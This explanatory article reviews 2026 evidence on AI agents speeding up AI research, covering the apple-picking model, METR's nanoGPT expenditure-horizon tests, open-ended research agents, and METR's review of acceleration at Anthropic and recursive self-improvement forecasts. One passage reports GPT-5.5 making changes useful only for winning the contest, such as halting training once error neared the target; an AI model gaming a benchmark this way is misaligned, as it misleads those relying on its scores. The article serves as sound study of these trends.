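Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, try to explain how AI agents can improve on the best human work and still be unable to replace researchers. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is:

- λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

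Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

For example, suppose an algorithm has 100 possible improvements of equal value, and agents can find 40 of them. For every $1,000 spent on them, agents find half of the remaining improvements within their reach, while people find 10% of all remaining improvements. The table shows how many improvements each strategy yields.

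| Total spending | Agents only | People only | $2,000 on agents, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

At first, the agents find improvements twice as fast as people, but people overtake them at about $4,600 of spending. It makes sense to switch to people well before then, because once the agents have found 30 improvements, another $1,000 would buy 5 more from them or 7 from people. Running the agents a second time is therefore much less useful than the first, so two agents are not worth two researchers.

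A better model starts the process again. Suppose we have spent $5,000 on the mixed strategy, and a new agent can reach 60 of the original 100 improvements. The agent finds about 11 of the remaining ones with the first $1,000 and about 5 with the second, after which people are again the better choice. Cunningham and Shetty expect each generation of models to bring a jump like this, followed by diminishing returns.

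AI's record on the Erdős problems looks similar. GPT-6 Astra failed repeatedly on most of Bloom's 68 conjectures, but OpenAI later found many more solutions with another model.

### Does progress keep accelerating?

Most economic models of AI research predict a lasting acceleration. Some assume that AI makes researchers more productive, and others assume that it can replace them, so cheaper computing has the same effect as hiring more researchers. In the example above, doubling people's productivity would let them find 19% of the remaining improvements for each $1,000 instead of 10%, for as long as they worked. In the apple-picking model, the agents leave fewer improvements to find, but people still find 10% of those for each $1,000 because the agents haven't made them more productive.

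AI research could be different because a better training method can produce a better agent. Suppose an agent's reach rises by 10 points, which exposes 10 new improvements. If each improvement raises the next agent's reach by 0.8 points, the later gains are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total rise levels off at 50 points. If each raises it by 1.2 points, the later gains are 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on, and progress accelerates without human help as long as new improvements remain equally plentiful. The outcome therefore depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered, which is hard to know in advance.

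On a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's unaided work on a well-studied problem is worth between a week and a month of a professional's time. Their analysis leaves out some important effects. AI also helps people work faster, people's discoveries can give agents new things to improve, and expensive experiments can slow down both people and agents.

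### What $10,000 buys

METR later tested this idea on nanoGPT by measuring what it calls an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress. In the apple example, it was about $4,600. After interviewing two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and up to five days to improve on the March 2026 record.

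Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human records. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, while METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganised data loading, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would not help much with other models. Some were useful only for winning the contest. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped training part of the model once its error was within about 0.001 of the target.

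These horizons depend heavily on METR's estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on unnecessary experiments, but it doubts that a more economical setup would have found much larger improvements, so cheaper agents would still have run out of ideas.

### Two research projects without a score

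An agent working on nanoGPT can get a score within minutes that shows whether an idea works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

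One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate allowance for chips.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for fixing a bug in the harness, which the team had to do. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

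In the project on tables, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests. In the other project, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which rejected the drafts in all 15 rounds of self-review and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, but they can't tell whether their own reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

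People chose the questions in both projects, as they did for the Erdős problems that AI systems solved. The agents therefore failed at other stages, when they had to judge their evidence and decide what to try next. OpenAI's model did this much better when it kept looking for a counterexample in the unit distance problem, but it could test each idea by reasoning alone. The agents at NeurIPS level needed experiments, and they chose small or artificial datasets that couldn't support general conclusions.

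This evidence is limited because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with AI research. The results describe the models available in mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

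Agents have been more successful at research whose results can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project by Wen and others on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem that matters for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Several agents worked on it in parallel and beat human researchers in a limited comparison. A program scored the trained models, so the agents could always check whether their results were improving.

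### Savings reported by AI companies

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up one operation in Gemini's training by 23%. METR notes that this reduced the total training time by only 1%. The operation must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved only about 5%. A company would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Cunningham and Shetty report that this recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. Both savings are worth a lot of money, but neither is a large step toward AI that improves itself.

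OpenAI reported a larger gain in 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI also said that the model had helped train a smaller one and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, does not mention this contribution. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its claim to be "making strong progress".

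Anthropic has published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September, Campbell (2026) reported that Anthropic put this share at 26%, up from under 1% in February (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the research went, because a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and still have to wait for the rest.

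### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what AI contributes inside a company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining data on Anthropic's models, computing power and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

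METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Since October 2025 this number had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic had made almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The unreleased models that METR saw made a difference to this estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that they raised it from about 1.7. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.)

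METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If we take the figures literally, AI added about 0.72 years of progress at the old pace, and other changes added 0.18. Those other changes probably mattered more in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI had also found an acceleration in three of its four measures of AI ability. That acceleration seemed to come from *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

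Anthropic's researchers mainly use the models as assistants. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, but that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that AI would speed up research before it could do all of it, but the speedup came sooner than he thought. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

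### How reliable is the estimate?

The factor of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic's models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

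The tests also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on the kind of work the agents failed at in the NeurIPS projects. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the acceleration is a return to the normal pace.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speedup would have risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason is plausible, but the removals leave the public unusually reliant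 on METR's judgement.

Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had relied on a small staff survey, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be poorly calibrated.

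Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, research overall might be only about twice as fast. Suppose AI does half of a 100-day project 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes about 54 days, which is only 1.85 times as fast. Similarly, Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before doesn't show that their research is eight times faster, because code is only part of research.

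### Public contests and private research

METR's two findings of 2026 can both be right. Its August survey covered public algorithms, and METR warned at the time that companies might be making discoveries they did not disclose. Anthropic's redactions make this explanation more likely, since the company says it removed information that could speed up other developers. The two studies also measured different things. A model can score higher because of better training data or more practice on suitable tasks, neither of which would make nanoGPT train faster.

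The apple-picking model is also consistent with steady acceleration for a while. Cunningham and Shetty expected the jumps to blur together because companies release new models frequently and AI also assists people. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it ruled out.

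Thezvi argues that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that agents will soon do unaided what they now do as assistants, which the trend in the index can't show. Ajeya Cotra of METR made the more limited claim that, from her reading of the review, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stands relative to that policy.

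The indexes may reflect different kinds of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of why Epoch AI's index differs from Anthropic's version of it. His best guess is that at the highest levels Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics, while Anthropic's contains more programming tasks that agents carry out over many steps. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because he thinks such programming matters more than mathematics for starting a cycle in which AI improves AI.
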